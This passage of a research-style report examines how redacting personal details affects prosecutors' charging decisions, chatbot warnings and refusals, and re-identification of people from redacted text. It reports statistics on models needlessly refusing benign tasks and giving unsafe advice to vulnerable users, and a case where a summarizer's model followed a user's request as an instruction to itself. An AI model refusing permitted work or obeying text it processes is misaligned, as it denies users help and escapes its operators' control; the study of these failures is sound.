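| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the redaction that California requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
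| What remains after bc2 | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| County demographics, alleged offenses and basic features of the text | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The last row is a baseline, since a prosecutor has to know the county and the alleged offense. Walia and colleagues calculate that bc2 removes 43.1% of the signal that remains after the required redaction. With the rounded figures in the table, that is

$$\frac{0.702 - 0.627}{0.702 - 0.529} \approx 43\%$$

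The required redaction removes about 41% of the original report's signal above the baseline, and bc2's additional redactions remove another 26%. The remaining third comes from clues that bc2 leaves in place, some of which may matter to the case. For example, Walia and colleagues argue that a prosecutor should see a victim's words unchanged, even if they are in African-American Vernacular English.

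The researchers simulated redaction by leaving out the scores for the hidden kinds of clue, so the four models never read a redacted report. The simulation assumes that the software misses nothing and that grok-4.3 kept the clues separate when scoring them. If a street name influenced its score for housing, for instance, some information about the location would have remained in the simulation.

In the 2021 pilot, an expert read redacted reports and estimated whether a Black person was involved, reaching an AUC of 0.70. A statistical model given only the alleged offenses reached 0.63. The two tests used different reports and questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that some signal about race remains.

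Even perfect redaction can't hide what a prosecutor already knows about the county. If 80% of the people arrested there are non-White, a prosecutor who always guesses "non-White" will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. The AUC in the table doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from comparisons between reports from the same county. The base rate also affects how a prosecutor interprets any remaining clue. A clue that is twice as common in reports about non-White people would raise the probability that the person is non-White from 80% to 89% in this county, and from 20% to 33% in a county where only 20% of the people arrested are non-White.

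Blinding could therefore lead prosecutors to make the same assumption about every case. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors may imagine every suspect as a member of the disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly, which would shrink the gap between groups but make the decisions worse.

### Does blinding change decisions?

In the 2021 pilot, redaction hardly changed charging rates, either overall or for particular races. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand, so there may have been little to correct. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* (Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong, 2025) examined decisions by grand jurors who saw defendants' names but not their race. The study found no discrimination against defendants with distinctively Black names, and estimated that racial bias explained at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions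 between Black and White defendants.

Blinding could also increase a disparity. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight?* cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar White defendants. Shaffer's concern is that blinding would prevent some prosecutors from knowingly offsetting earlier unfairness, such as biased policing.

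A randomized trial should provide better evidence. Its registration, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko's *Blind Justice* (2023), describes a plan to have a computer assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either the usual procedure or a blind review followed by a full one. The main question is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure how much time the extra review takes and whether prosecutors charge more people overall, perhaps because they feel less empathy for someone without a name. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

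A null result would be hard to interpret because the trial could miss a smaller effect. The researchers calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if Black and Hispanic people were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher without blinding, and blinding removed 90% of that gap. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance would fall to roughly one in three if blinding removed only half of the gap.

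### Recovering hidden facts in a second review

Redaction can hide a fact that should decide a case. Suppose a court has ordered a man to stay away from 12 Oak Street, and the police arrest him outside Lee's Bakery, which is at that address. The software replaces the address with [Location 1] and the bakery with [Location 2]. The prosecutor sees no violation of the order and decides not to charge. In the second review, the prosecutor sees from the full file that the two places are the same, brings a charge, and records the reason.

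The second review therefore limits the harm from over-redaction and broken links between placeholders. It also lets prosecutors use photographs and video, which would be impractical to redact. The written explanations can show which hidden details mattered. If many decisions change because of locations, for example, the software may be removing too much. A change without a convincing reason could indicate bias.

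A law firm or hospital could use the same procedure with a language model as the first reader. The model would answer from the redacted text, and someone entitled to see the full file would then check the answer and record any correction. The redacted reading has to come first because a reader who has already seen the full file can't give an independent first opinion. For the same reason, prior knowledge of a case prevented many blind reviews in California.

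But the second review lets the prosecutor see the suspect's race before making the final decision. A prosecutor can still use that information to offset earlier unfairness or to act on bias, although they would have to explain in writing any change from their first decision. The trial's registration mentions the risk that prosecutors may stick to their first decision to avoid writing the explanation.

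California's blind review also doesn't cover the choice of individual charges, which the law leaves entirely to the second review. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, which traced sentencing disparities between Black and White defendants mainly to prosecutors' use of charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences.

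## Warnings and refusals when facts about the user are missing

A chatbot user often acts on the first answer, so if a filter has hidden the fact that called for a warning, no second review catches the mistake. A California prosecutor, by contrast, sees the full file before making the final charging decision.

### Four ways a hidden fact can matter

Hiding a personal detail can make an answer more dangerous or less useful, but can also improve it. The table shows four invented prompts.

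| What the detail does | Original prompt | After the filter | Likely change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a warning | I'm 30 weeks pregnant. How much ibuprofen can I take for back pain? | I'm [HEALTH-1]. How much ibuprofen can I take for back pain? | The model gives the usual adult dose and doesn't say that the drug can harm the baby |
| Shows that the request targets someone | My ex-wife has a court order against me and has moved to 14 Mill Lane. When is the street quietest? | [PERSON-1] has moved to [ADDRESS-1]. When is the street quietest? | The model assumes that the user wants to unload a van |
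| Shows a legitimate purpose | I'm a nurse on a children's ward. How much paracetamol would poison a child of 20 kg? | I'm [JOB-1]. How much paracetamol would poison a child of 20 kg? | The model refuses |
| Prompts a needless refusal | I have bipolar disorder. Plan a weekend in Rome for me. | I have [HEALTH-1]. Plan a weekend in Rome for me. | The model plans the trip instead of sending the user to a doctor |

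A filter that looks only for names, addresses and similar identifiers would leave the pregnancy, the court order, the nurse's job and the diagnosis in the text. It would remove them only if it also hid sensitive facts, as the search by Zhou and colleagues did. Even then, a marker such as [HEALTH-1] shows that the user mentioned something about their health, so a careful model could ask what it was, but it would have no reason to ask if the filter deleted the whole sentence.

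### What the missing fact is worth

Suppose 2% of the people who ask a certain question are at risk from the usual answer. Harm to one of them counts as 100 units, and a warning counts as 5 because it takes time to read, may cause worry and makes people less attentive to later warnings. Assume for now that a warning always prevents the harm.

| Policy | Calculation | Average loss per question |
|---|---|---|
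| Never warn | 0.02 × 100 | 2 |
| Warn everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Warn only the people at risk | 0.02 × 5 | 0.1 |

If the filter hides who is at risk, the model can't warn only those people. Its best policy given the filtered text is never to warn, which lowers the average result by 1.9 units per question compared with knowing who is at risk. Over 10,000 questions, 200 people who would otherwise have been warned come to harm.

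In general, if a share $p$ of askers is at risk, harm costs $h$ and a warning costs $c$, warning everyone is better than warning nobody when

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

Here the threshold is 5%. If the harm were a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.5% and the model should warn everyone. Redaction would then add a loss of 4.9 units per question, almost entirely from warnings to people who don't need them. So the same missing fact can lead to too few warnings or too many, depending on how bad the harm is.

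Warnings don't always work. If half of the people at risk ignore theirs, warning only the people at risk leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × (5 + 50) = 1.1 units, so knowing who they are reduces the loss by 0.9 units instead of 1.9. Refusals follow the same rule but have a higher threshold, because an honest user loses the whole answer. If that loss is 30 units and the harm is 100, refusing makes sense only when more than 30% of the people who send that prompt would cause the harm. Very few people who ask when a street is quiet are looking for an ex-wife, so without the court order a model will normally answer.

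### Experiments that add a personal detail

No one appears to have published an experiment that redacted users' prompts and counted how many warnings disappeared. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 42% of their hiring prompts with placeholders, but this was an incidental result in a study of bias, and the task, scoring résumés, didn't require protecting anyone. The rest of the evidence is indirect. Researchers added facts about the user to a prompt, or told a judge about the user, and measured what changed.

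*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about food and dieting, is the closest to a direct test. The researchers wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. The statement was either neutral, such as a wish to eat well, or risky, meaning that the user disclosed an eating disorder, asked on behalf of a friend who had one, or claimed a professional's authority or approval. Some requests were ordinary, such as "Can I eat butter?", and others were restrictive, such as a request for a meal plan of at most 1,000 calories a day. The table shows the percentage of complete refusals by three small open-weight models.

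| Model | Ordinary request, neutral statement | Ordinary request, risky statement | Restrictive request, neutral statement | Restrictive request, risky statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.1 | 94.4 | 1.9 | 82.9 |

If a filter removed the risky statement, Gemma's refusals of restrictive meal plans might fall from 83% to about 2%. The redacted prompt would most resemble one that pairs a restrictive request with a neutral statement. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated a sample of the answers. When the models gave advice in response to that pairing, the clinician judged 71% of it unsafe.

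The real effect of redaction could be smaller, because the neutral prompts contained a different, innocent statement where a redacted prompt would have a gap or a marker, and a marker might make a model more careful. All three models also date from 2024.

Losing a refusal isn't always bad for the user. The clinician rated all the complete refusals as safe, but refusing to tell someone with anorexia whether they can eat butter doesn't help them much. Pucci and colleagues report that clinicians wanted answers to balance safety with empathy. The word "anorexia" therefore triggers some refusals that protect the user and others that may be needless, and a filter that removes the word removes both kinds of refusal.

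Yildirim (2026) measured needless refusals more directly in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*. Models were asked to carry out 176 tasks using software tools, in a harmful version and a benign one. Each prompt had no biography, a bland biography about an office job and hobbies, or the same biography followed by "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the bland biography and 46.0% with the added sentence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%.

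More than half of the increase for Opus came from the bland biography, which contained nothing sensitive. A filter that removed only the health sentence would reverse about 8 of the 18 points. Yildirim describes the effect of that sentence as modest and not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness instead didn't consistently have the same effect.

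Personal details also made models refuse more of the harmful tasks. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of them without a biography and 61.9% with the biography and the health sentence. So a filter that removes personal details may reduce useful refusals as well as needless ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) similarly found that models answered more safe prompts, but also more unsafe ones, after a program reworded the prompts to avoid words that trigger refusals.

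A sensitive detail can also distort an answer without causing a refusal. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model gave a substantive answer to all 50 mental health questions, whether the user mentioned being straight, being LGBTQIA+ or neither. But it commented on the user's identity in 39 answers to LGBTQIA+ users and only two to straight users. One answer treated the user's entire problem as a matter of sexual identity.

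The evidence on the nurse's question is mixed. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. Refusals were rare, but stating a profession evidently doesn't guarantee an answer. Users can also lie about their profession, and Qwen complied much more often with the dieting requests when the user falsely claimed professional authority. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) argues more generally that personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate. Hiding a profession would thus hurt honest nurses but also stop some people from pretending to be nurses.

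### What the judge knew and what the model knew

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same advice is equally safe for different people. GPT-4o wrote typical health and finance questions based on Reddit posts, without personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

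OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The context-blind rating was based only on the question and the answer, while the context-aware rating also took a profile into account.

| Topic and model | Context-blind | Aware, low vulnerability | Aware, medium | Aware, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
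| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Both ratings were of the same answers, so the drop reflects only the information available to the judge.

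Part of the two-point drop may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed o3 to take off a point for a highly vulnerable user and add one for a user with low vulnerability. That rule explains at most half of the drop. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the ratings against those of human experts.

One of their cases shows what the judge objected to. A 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model tells her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat a little less if her weight hasn't changed after two or three weeks. It ends with a general warning that people with a history of disordered eating should see a professional, but by then it has already given her detailed instructions that could cause a relapse.

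A second case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The model suggests putting the money in a savings account while deciding, then paying off any expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues call the first step financially damaging, because the card charges over 20% interest and the account pays about 4%. On $3,500, the difference is roughly $11 a week, and paying off the debt is the very next step. The answer also includes questions about debts and savings, but only after all the advice.

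In a second experiment, the researchers included one, three or five facts from the user's profile, such as age, income or state of health, in each question to the answering models. With five facts, the context-aware rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, closing less than half of the original two-point gap.

In some cases, the difference between the two ratings shrank by more than that. For Gemini's financial advice, it fell from 1.88 to 0.71 points. But the context-blind judge also read the question, which now contained the five facts, so it had some information about the user's situation. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect stricter context-blind ratings rather than better advice. The rise in the context-aware rating better measures how much the facts helped the user.

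The researchers chose the facts in two ways. They asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice, and they asked ordinary chatbot users which ones they would probably mention. Which list they used made no significant difference, because the two largely agreed. For questions about diet, both groups named age, health, sex, family situation and income. If users behave as they say they would, they already volunteer most of the facts that matter, and a filter that hides sensitive details removes those facts.

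### Real health conversations in four countries

*Safe for Whom?* used invented profiles and questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same rating method to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A program on each person's computer removed names, e-mail addresses and similar details before the upload.

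Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. In context-blind ratings, 21% to 26% of each country's health conversations were high-risk.

For 5,657 of the conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the same user had revealed in earlier chats, such as illnesses, habits or money problems. When the judge also had this profile, the share of conversations it rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. Of the conversations it had rated low-risk without the profile, 25.8% became high-risk, and the figure was between 25% and 27% in every country. Between 6% and 10% of those it had rated high-risk, depending on the country, became low-risk.

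The ranking of topics changed too. Fitness advice looked fairly safe in context-blind ratings, with 28% to 38% of conversations rated high-risk, but the range rose to 55% to 68% when the judge had user profiles. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to tone the muscles. The judge scored this advice 6 without the user's profile and 1 with it, because the user had had surgery on the small intestine and lifting could cause a hernia.

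Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the rule that lets the judge adjust the score by a point, so they checked whether it explained the drop. The rule doesn't apply to the judge's separate ratings of the likelihood of harm, its severity and the quality of the safeguards. With profiles, all three ratings moved toward higher risk, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These ratings also accounted for most of the variation in how much the overall score changed.

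So the one-point rule isn't the whole explanation. But the same judge produced all the ratings after being told to look for vulnerabilities, which might make any answer seem riskier. The low-vulnerability profiles in *Safe for Whom?* are some evidence against this, since reading them didn't lower the ratings, although the judge could add a point for those users. A stronger check would be to give the judge another user's profile and see whether the ratings still fell. Some conversations would also cross the threshold if the judge simply rated them again, so "one in four" is approximate. The figure also applies only to users who had already revealed something about themselves, and their conversations were riskier than average to begin with.

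ChatGPT always had the current conversation, but the study doesn't establish whether it also had access to earlier ones. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the important fact somewhere, sometimes in the same conversation. Missing information is only part of the problem, since they report that ChatGPT used such facts to adapt its tone and content but didn't add warnings.

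### Models that have the fact and ignore it

Redacting facts about a user removes a protection only if the model would have used those facts to warn the user or refuse. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, which tests whether models refuse requests that are unsafe for a particular user. It contains 157 user profiles, most of which describe a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with that profile. For example, a pregnant user asks a shopping agent to buy beer. Another 429 prompts, which the model should fulfill, pair such requests with an ordinary profile, such as a healthy adult without a criminal record.

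Even with the profile in the prompt, the 18 models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests, compared with 18.4% of the requests from ordinary users, so on average they hardly took the user into account. The comparison is rough because the smaller set may contain a different mix of requests, but it gives some idea of what would be lost if a filter hid the profile.

The researchers also tested a two-step remedy on the 15 models that can follow instructions. The model first lists what it should avoid telling this user or doing for them, and then answers with that list in view. The table gives refusals in percent and differences in percentage points.

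| Model | Refused, risky for this user | Refused, ordinary user | Difference | Difference with two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4 | 8.2 | −0.8 | 14.2 |
| Average of 15 models | 21.3 | 20.2 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

As models get better at using facts about the user, redacting those facts does more harm. Hiding the profile would have greatly reduced the protection Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its users, particularly with the two-step method, but would have barely changed the protection from GPT-4o mini.

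The scores don't measure safety very well, because only a refusal counted as safe. A model that sold the beer but mentioned the risk to the baby would fail. The researchers also cut off every answer after 100 tokens, so a later warning wouldn't appear. Some of the expected refusals are debatable too. One example counts it as unsafe to help a person with depression buy margarita ingredients, but many people with depression would resent a shop that refused to serve them.

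All these models are old now, but recent ones still have trouble when the facts are scattered. *P-ContextBench* (2026) spreads each user's habits, goals and limits over about 180 fragments of invented phone data. Current low-cost models were right less than 60% of the time when deciding which actions the user's limits ruled out. They did no better at following changes over time or inferring broader patterns.

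### Reviewing conversations after redaction

A company or hospital that checks its chatbot's answers may let reviewers see only redacted conversations, so their ratings can only be context-blind. If they rated 10,000 conversations like the ones with profiles in the four-country study, and made the same judgments as Gemini, they would pass about 7,070. Roughly 1,820 of those would be high-risk for the person who asked.

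The errors also depend on whether the filter ran before or after the chatbot answered. If it ran before, the chatbot and the reviewer are missing the same facts. When those facts would make the usual dose of ibuprofen a bad answer, the review can't catch the mistake.

If the filter runs after the chatbot has answered the original text, a reviewer who reads the filtered version may misjudge a good answer. Suppose the chatbot told the pregnant user not to take ibuprofen and to call her midwife. A reviewer who sees [HEALTH-1] instead of her pregnancy may rate this as an overcautious answer to a simple question about a painkiller. If the company then trains its model on such ratings, it could teach the model to leave out warnings that depend on facts about the user.

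Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "depends on a hidden fact" instead of choosing between safe and unsafe. A few people with permission to see the originals could then reread those conversations and a random sample of the ones that passed. This is the same idea as California's second review. The sample should include plenty of fitness and emotional support conversations, where knowing about the user changed the ratings most.

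Keeping one user's conversations together under a pseudonym also helps. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the extra risks in data without names because the health facts were still there and they knew which chats came from the same person. If the chats had been reviewed separately, one reviewer might have seen the intestinal operation and another the advice to lift weights. But linked chats also reveal more about the user, which makes identification easier.

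### Keeping the fact without the name

The simplest remedy is to leave safety-relevant facts in the text. *MedRealMM* (2026), a collection of Chinese online medical consultations, replaces names, hospitals, full dates and similar details with typed placeholders but keeps the patient's age, sex, main complaint and duration of symptoms. It excludes cases that can't be understood without an identifying detail. A chatbot's filter could do the same, but it would have to warn the user instead of excluding the case.

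Medicine names should normally stay too. Few medicines identify anyone, and a detector does the same damage whether it removes them by mistake or on purpose. Removing only part of a name is no better. In an example from Aghakasiri and colleagues, "ferric maltol", an iron supplement, becomes "maltol", and a doctor can no longer tell from the name that the patient is taking iron.

If the exact age is too revealing, an age band can replace it, but the band has to fit the decision. In the UK, children under 16 shouldn't normally take aspirin. The band "under 16" shows whether this advice applies to a user, which "aged 10 to 19" doesn't, and it reveals less about most users.

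Even a well-chosen band gives only partial information. In the earlier example, suppose a fifth of askers belong to an age band in which 8% are at risk, and 0.5% of the others are. Overall, 2% are still at risk. If the model warns everyone in the band and nobody else, the loss is

$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0.005 \times 100 = 1.4$$

That is better than 2 but much worse than the 0.1 possible when the model can identify exactly who is at risk. The band provides about a third of the benefit of knowing the hidden fact.

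A flag can do better than a general notice that details are missing, because it gives the model the relevant fact. A hospital's system could replace a patient's name and birth date but add "minor", "pregnant" or "takes a blood thinner" to the prompt. A general notice made no consistent difference to GPT-4o mini's benchmark scores.

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in favor of using flags. The researchers built about 2,900 invented cases in which whether to allow a request depends on the user. GPT-4o, used as a safety guard, caught 24.8% of the unsafe requests when it saw only the request. Adding a chat history that revealed the user's situation didn't help (24.6%). The researchers' system, which first turns the history into a structured profile, caught 61.6%. It also writes safety rules for each user and checks the model's plan and answer, so it's unclear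 how much of the gain comes from the profile.

The system extracted health and psychological conditions correctly 89% of the time, but age, sex and marital status only 68% of the time. A flag such as "minor" should therefore come from a record where possible, rather than a model's guess. A verified flag also guards against false claims by users. If a hospital's login system attaches the flag "clinician", a nurse gets an answer about paracetamol, but a stranger who claims to be a nurse doesn't.

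Flags have two drawbacks. Someone has to decide in advance which facts to flag, and no list will include every operation or allergy that could matter. A flag may also cause the needless refusals that Yildirim found after a single vague sentence about mental health. The filter should include a flag only when it is relevant to the question, and should make it specific. Pucci and colleagues found that models seemed to protect users less when the prompt named a less familiar eating disorder, so "health condition" would probably work less well than "anorexia".

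Before giving a dose of ibuprofen, the model could also ask whether the user is pregnant or takes other medicines. A plain "yes" contains nothing for a filter to remove, although it still discloses something about the user's health. If answering the question adds 1 unit of loss for each user and everyone answers correctly, the average loss is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If a fifth of the people at risk answer wrongly, it rises to about 1.5, which is still below 2.

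Asking works only if the question comes before the advice, which it didn't in the inheritance case. Asking could also replace some refusals. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals said that clinicians explore the need behind a request, while chatbots often misread it. One discussed a chatbot's refusal to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. A clinician would have tried to find out why the user was asking.

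For a single well-known risk, a short condition at the start of the answer may burden the user less than a question: "If you're pregnant, don't take ibuprofen without asking your doctor or midwife." If the burden of reading that sentence is 1 unit instead of 5, giving it to everyone is less of a burden than asking. With ten such risks, the conditions add up to 10 units, and the important sentence gets lost among the others.

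Asking the man about his intentions won't protect the ex-wife he is looking for, because he won't answer honestly, and a conditional warning won't stop him. The filter has to keep the facts that reveal the danger, for example by writing "[EX-WIFE-1], who has a court order against me, has moved to [ADDRESS-1]". The model can then refuse without learning anyone's name or address.

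## Identifying people from redacted text

Keeping a fact such as an age band or a court order can make a model's answer safer, but every fact left in a text narrows down who it could be about. Apart from leaks through the model's own answers, a reader can identify someone if the detector missed a name, if the remaining details together fit only one person, or if the same details appear in an outside source that names the person.

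### From 40,000 people to one

Take an invented sentence from a redacted e-mail:

> [PERSON], a primary school teacher in Harnwick, has twins and keeps bees.

Suppose Harnwick has 40,000 residents.

| What the reader knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Harnwick | 40,000 |
| Also teaches at a primary school | 400 |
| Also has twins | 9 |
| Also keeps bees | 1 |

None of the three facts identifies the teacher by itself, since 900 people in the town have twins and 60 keep bees. All three together still don't give the reader a name, but a colleague could recall it, and a stranger might find it on the local beekeeping club's website. If the program had written "a town in England" instead of Harnwick, about 20 people would fit, assuming the three traits are equally common elsewhere and unrelated to each other.

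Dates and places narrow down who someone could be the fastest. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and sex are enough to uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A zip code with 10,000 residents has about 58,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex (80 years × 365 days × 2), so most residents have a combination that nobody else there has. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) recounts how Sweeney also found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without names by matching it with an easily obtained outside source.

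### When the detector misses a name

Maier and colleagues tested how much an attacker could recover after replacement, in the same Erlangen study that measured how much replacement hurt performance on clinical tasks. Their main test used Enron e-mails because the message headers show who each person is. The attacker took the words around mentions of a person in some messages and looked for the closest match among 3,697 people in other messages.

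With the original e-mails, the attacker ranked the correct person first 71.98% of the time. After 13 detectors found the names and a program replaced them with surrogates, the figure fell to 0.93%. An attacker trained on examples involving other people reached 3.94%, which is 146 times the rate expected from guessing.

The results were worse when the detectors found fewer names. The table gives the figures for the untrained attacker.

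| What the program replaced | Name words found | Names left in clear text | Correct person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | All | 71.98% |
| Anything that one of the detectors marked | 99.1% | 152 | 0.93% |
| Only what two detectors agreed on | 83.1% | 1,816 | 5.09% |
| Only what all detectors agreed on | 4.4% | | 25.51% |

The strongest protection was expensive, because the program also altered 38% of the words in the e-mails that identified nobody.

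As with California's police reports, a low error rate per word can still expose many documents. In a set of court judgments, the detectors found 99.6% of the words in people's names, but 47 of the 1,268 judgments still contained a name. In the German cardiology letters, they missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but 9.5% of the letters still contained some kind of identifier that Maier and colleagues had meant to replace.

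The matching attack rarely worked on the cardiology letters, where even the trained attacker was right in only about one of 138 attempts. But even from the original letters, it identified only 2.73% of people, because most people appeared in a single letter and the wording varies little from person to person. The low success rate is therefore mostly due to the kind of text, not the protection. The letters also kept their dates, which are quasi-identifiers.

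Maier and colleagues also tried to match surrogates with real names by frequency, assuming that a common surrogate probably stands for a common name. This identified nobody when they used a public list of names.

In another attack, a language model received a passage with one person marked and ten candidate names. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows how often the model chose the right name, in percent.

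| Text | Surrogates | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| News and other genres | 29.0 | 63.0 |
| Cardiology letters | 8.5 | 12.0 |

The judgments and news texts are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Maier and colleagues think that a placeholder lets the model recall the original name, while a surrogate suggests a false one and interferes with recall. The cardiology letters aren't freely available, which would explain why neither form helped the model there. But surrogates don't protect better against an attacker who knows how the program works, because the attacker can replace every surrogate with "[PERSON]" and get the text with typed placeholders.

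### Whose names get missed

Some name detectors work better for some racial groups than for others. In 2022, Mansfield and colleagues inserted thousands of names into 32 customer service messages and ran three widely used detectors on them. They compared first names that are about equally common in the United States but mostly belong to different groups. Google's tool missed 51.2% of the names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6% of those associated with white people. Amazon's missed 38.2% and 25.3%, respectively. Microsoft's Presidio missed 29.2% and 25.8%, but that difference was not significant.

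Among first names given to children in New York, Google's tool missed 56.3% of those associated with Black families and 29.2% of those associated with white families, though the researchers didn't match these names by frequency. But in one test, the same tool missed fewer Hispanic names than white names. All three tools did much better with the full names of members of Congress, so part of the problem is that a first name alone gives a detector little information.

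Newer detectors have the same weakness if their training data are narrow. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained small models on hospital notes with American names, addresses and telephone numbers. One model, BERT, found 99% of the identifiers in similar notes, but between 75% and 83% when the researchers filled the notes with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. Whether the names were men's or women's made little difference.

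A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, found at least 95% of the identifiers in every version but also removed many harmless words. BERT did better when trained on varied identifiers, finding over 98% in each of the five versions, even when that version was left out of its training data. The invented identifiers came from fixed lists, so real names and addresses could be harder to find.

Some names are hard to recognize because they look like something else. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. "Adomite" is a real surname, but models took it for a substance in a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite". GPT-5 recognized 97% of popular first names and 72% of the unusual names, while GPT-5-mini recognized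 nearly 100% of the popular names and 86% of the unusual ones.

The test shows a worst case, because the short texts were deliberately ambiguous and human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often got wrong. The problem can still occur in real systems. Pham and colleagues ran invented conversations through the published prompts of Clio, a tool that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to summarize what its users do. About 4% of the summaries contained the unusual name. When the user had also asked the chatbot to leave the name unchanged, 18% did, apparently because Clio's model treated the request as an instruction to itself.

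Other identifiers are obvious only to people who know the institution. In *LLM-Redactor*'s tests with invented prompts, Presidio missed 80% of employee numbers at first and none after the researchers added a pattern for them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, including 61 local ones such as "TCH" (the hospital) and "Mark Wallace Tower". When the prompt named these kinds of identifier, Claude missed only 13 of the 61, but it also removed more harmless text.

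The human annotators also missed some identifiers. The models redacted 414 possible identifiers that the annotators hadn't labeled, and all 49 that an expert checked were genuine. Because recall is measured against human labels, a detector's recall can look better than it is when people and software overlook the same identifiers.

### Identity without a name

Even a perfect detector leaves descriptions that point to one person. *LLM-Redactor* used invented prompts with phrases such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". A language model checked 20 of these prompts after redaction. It judged that 95% still identified the same person or organization after placeholders had replaced the names the detector found, and that all of them did after another model had also rewritten the prompts.

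The paper calls this its strongest negative result, but the judge was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. It also answered yes for 95% of the original prompts, so its answers can't show whether redaction helped. The judge was given the correct details too, so it didn't have to identify anyone. A better test is whether someone without those details can identify the person. The general point is still plausible, since deleting the executive's job and marriage might make a question about a conflict of interest impossible to answer.

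### Court rulings and Wikipedia pages in 2023

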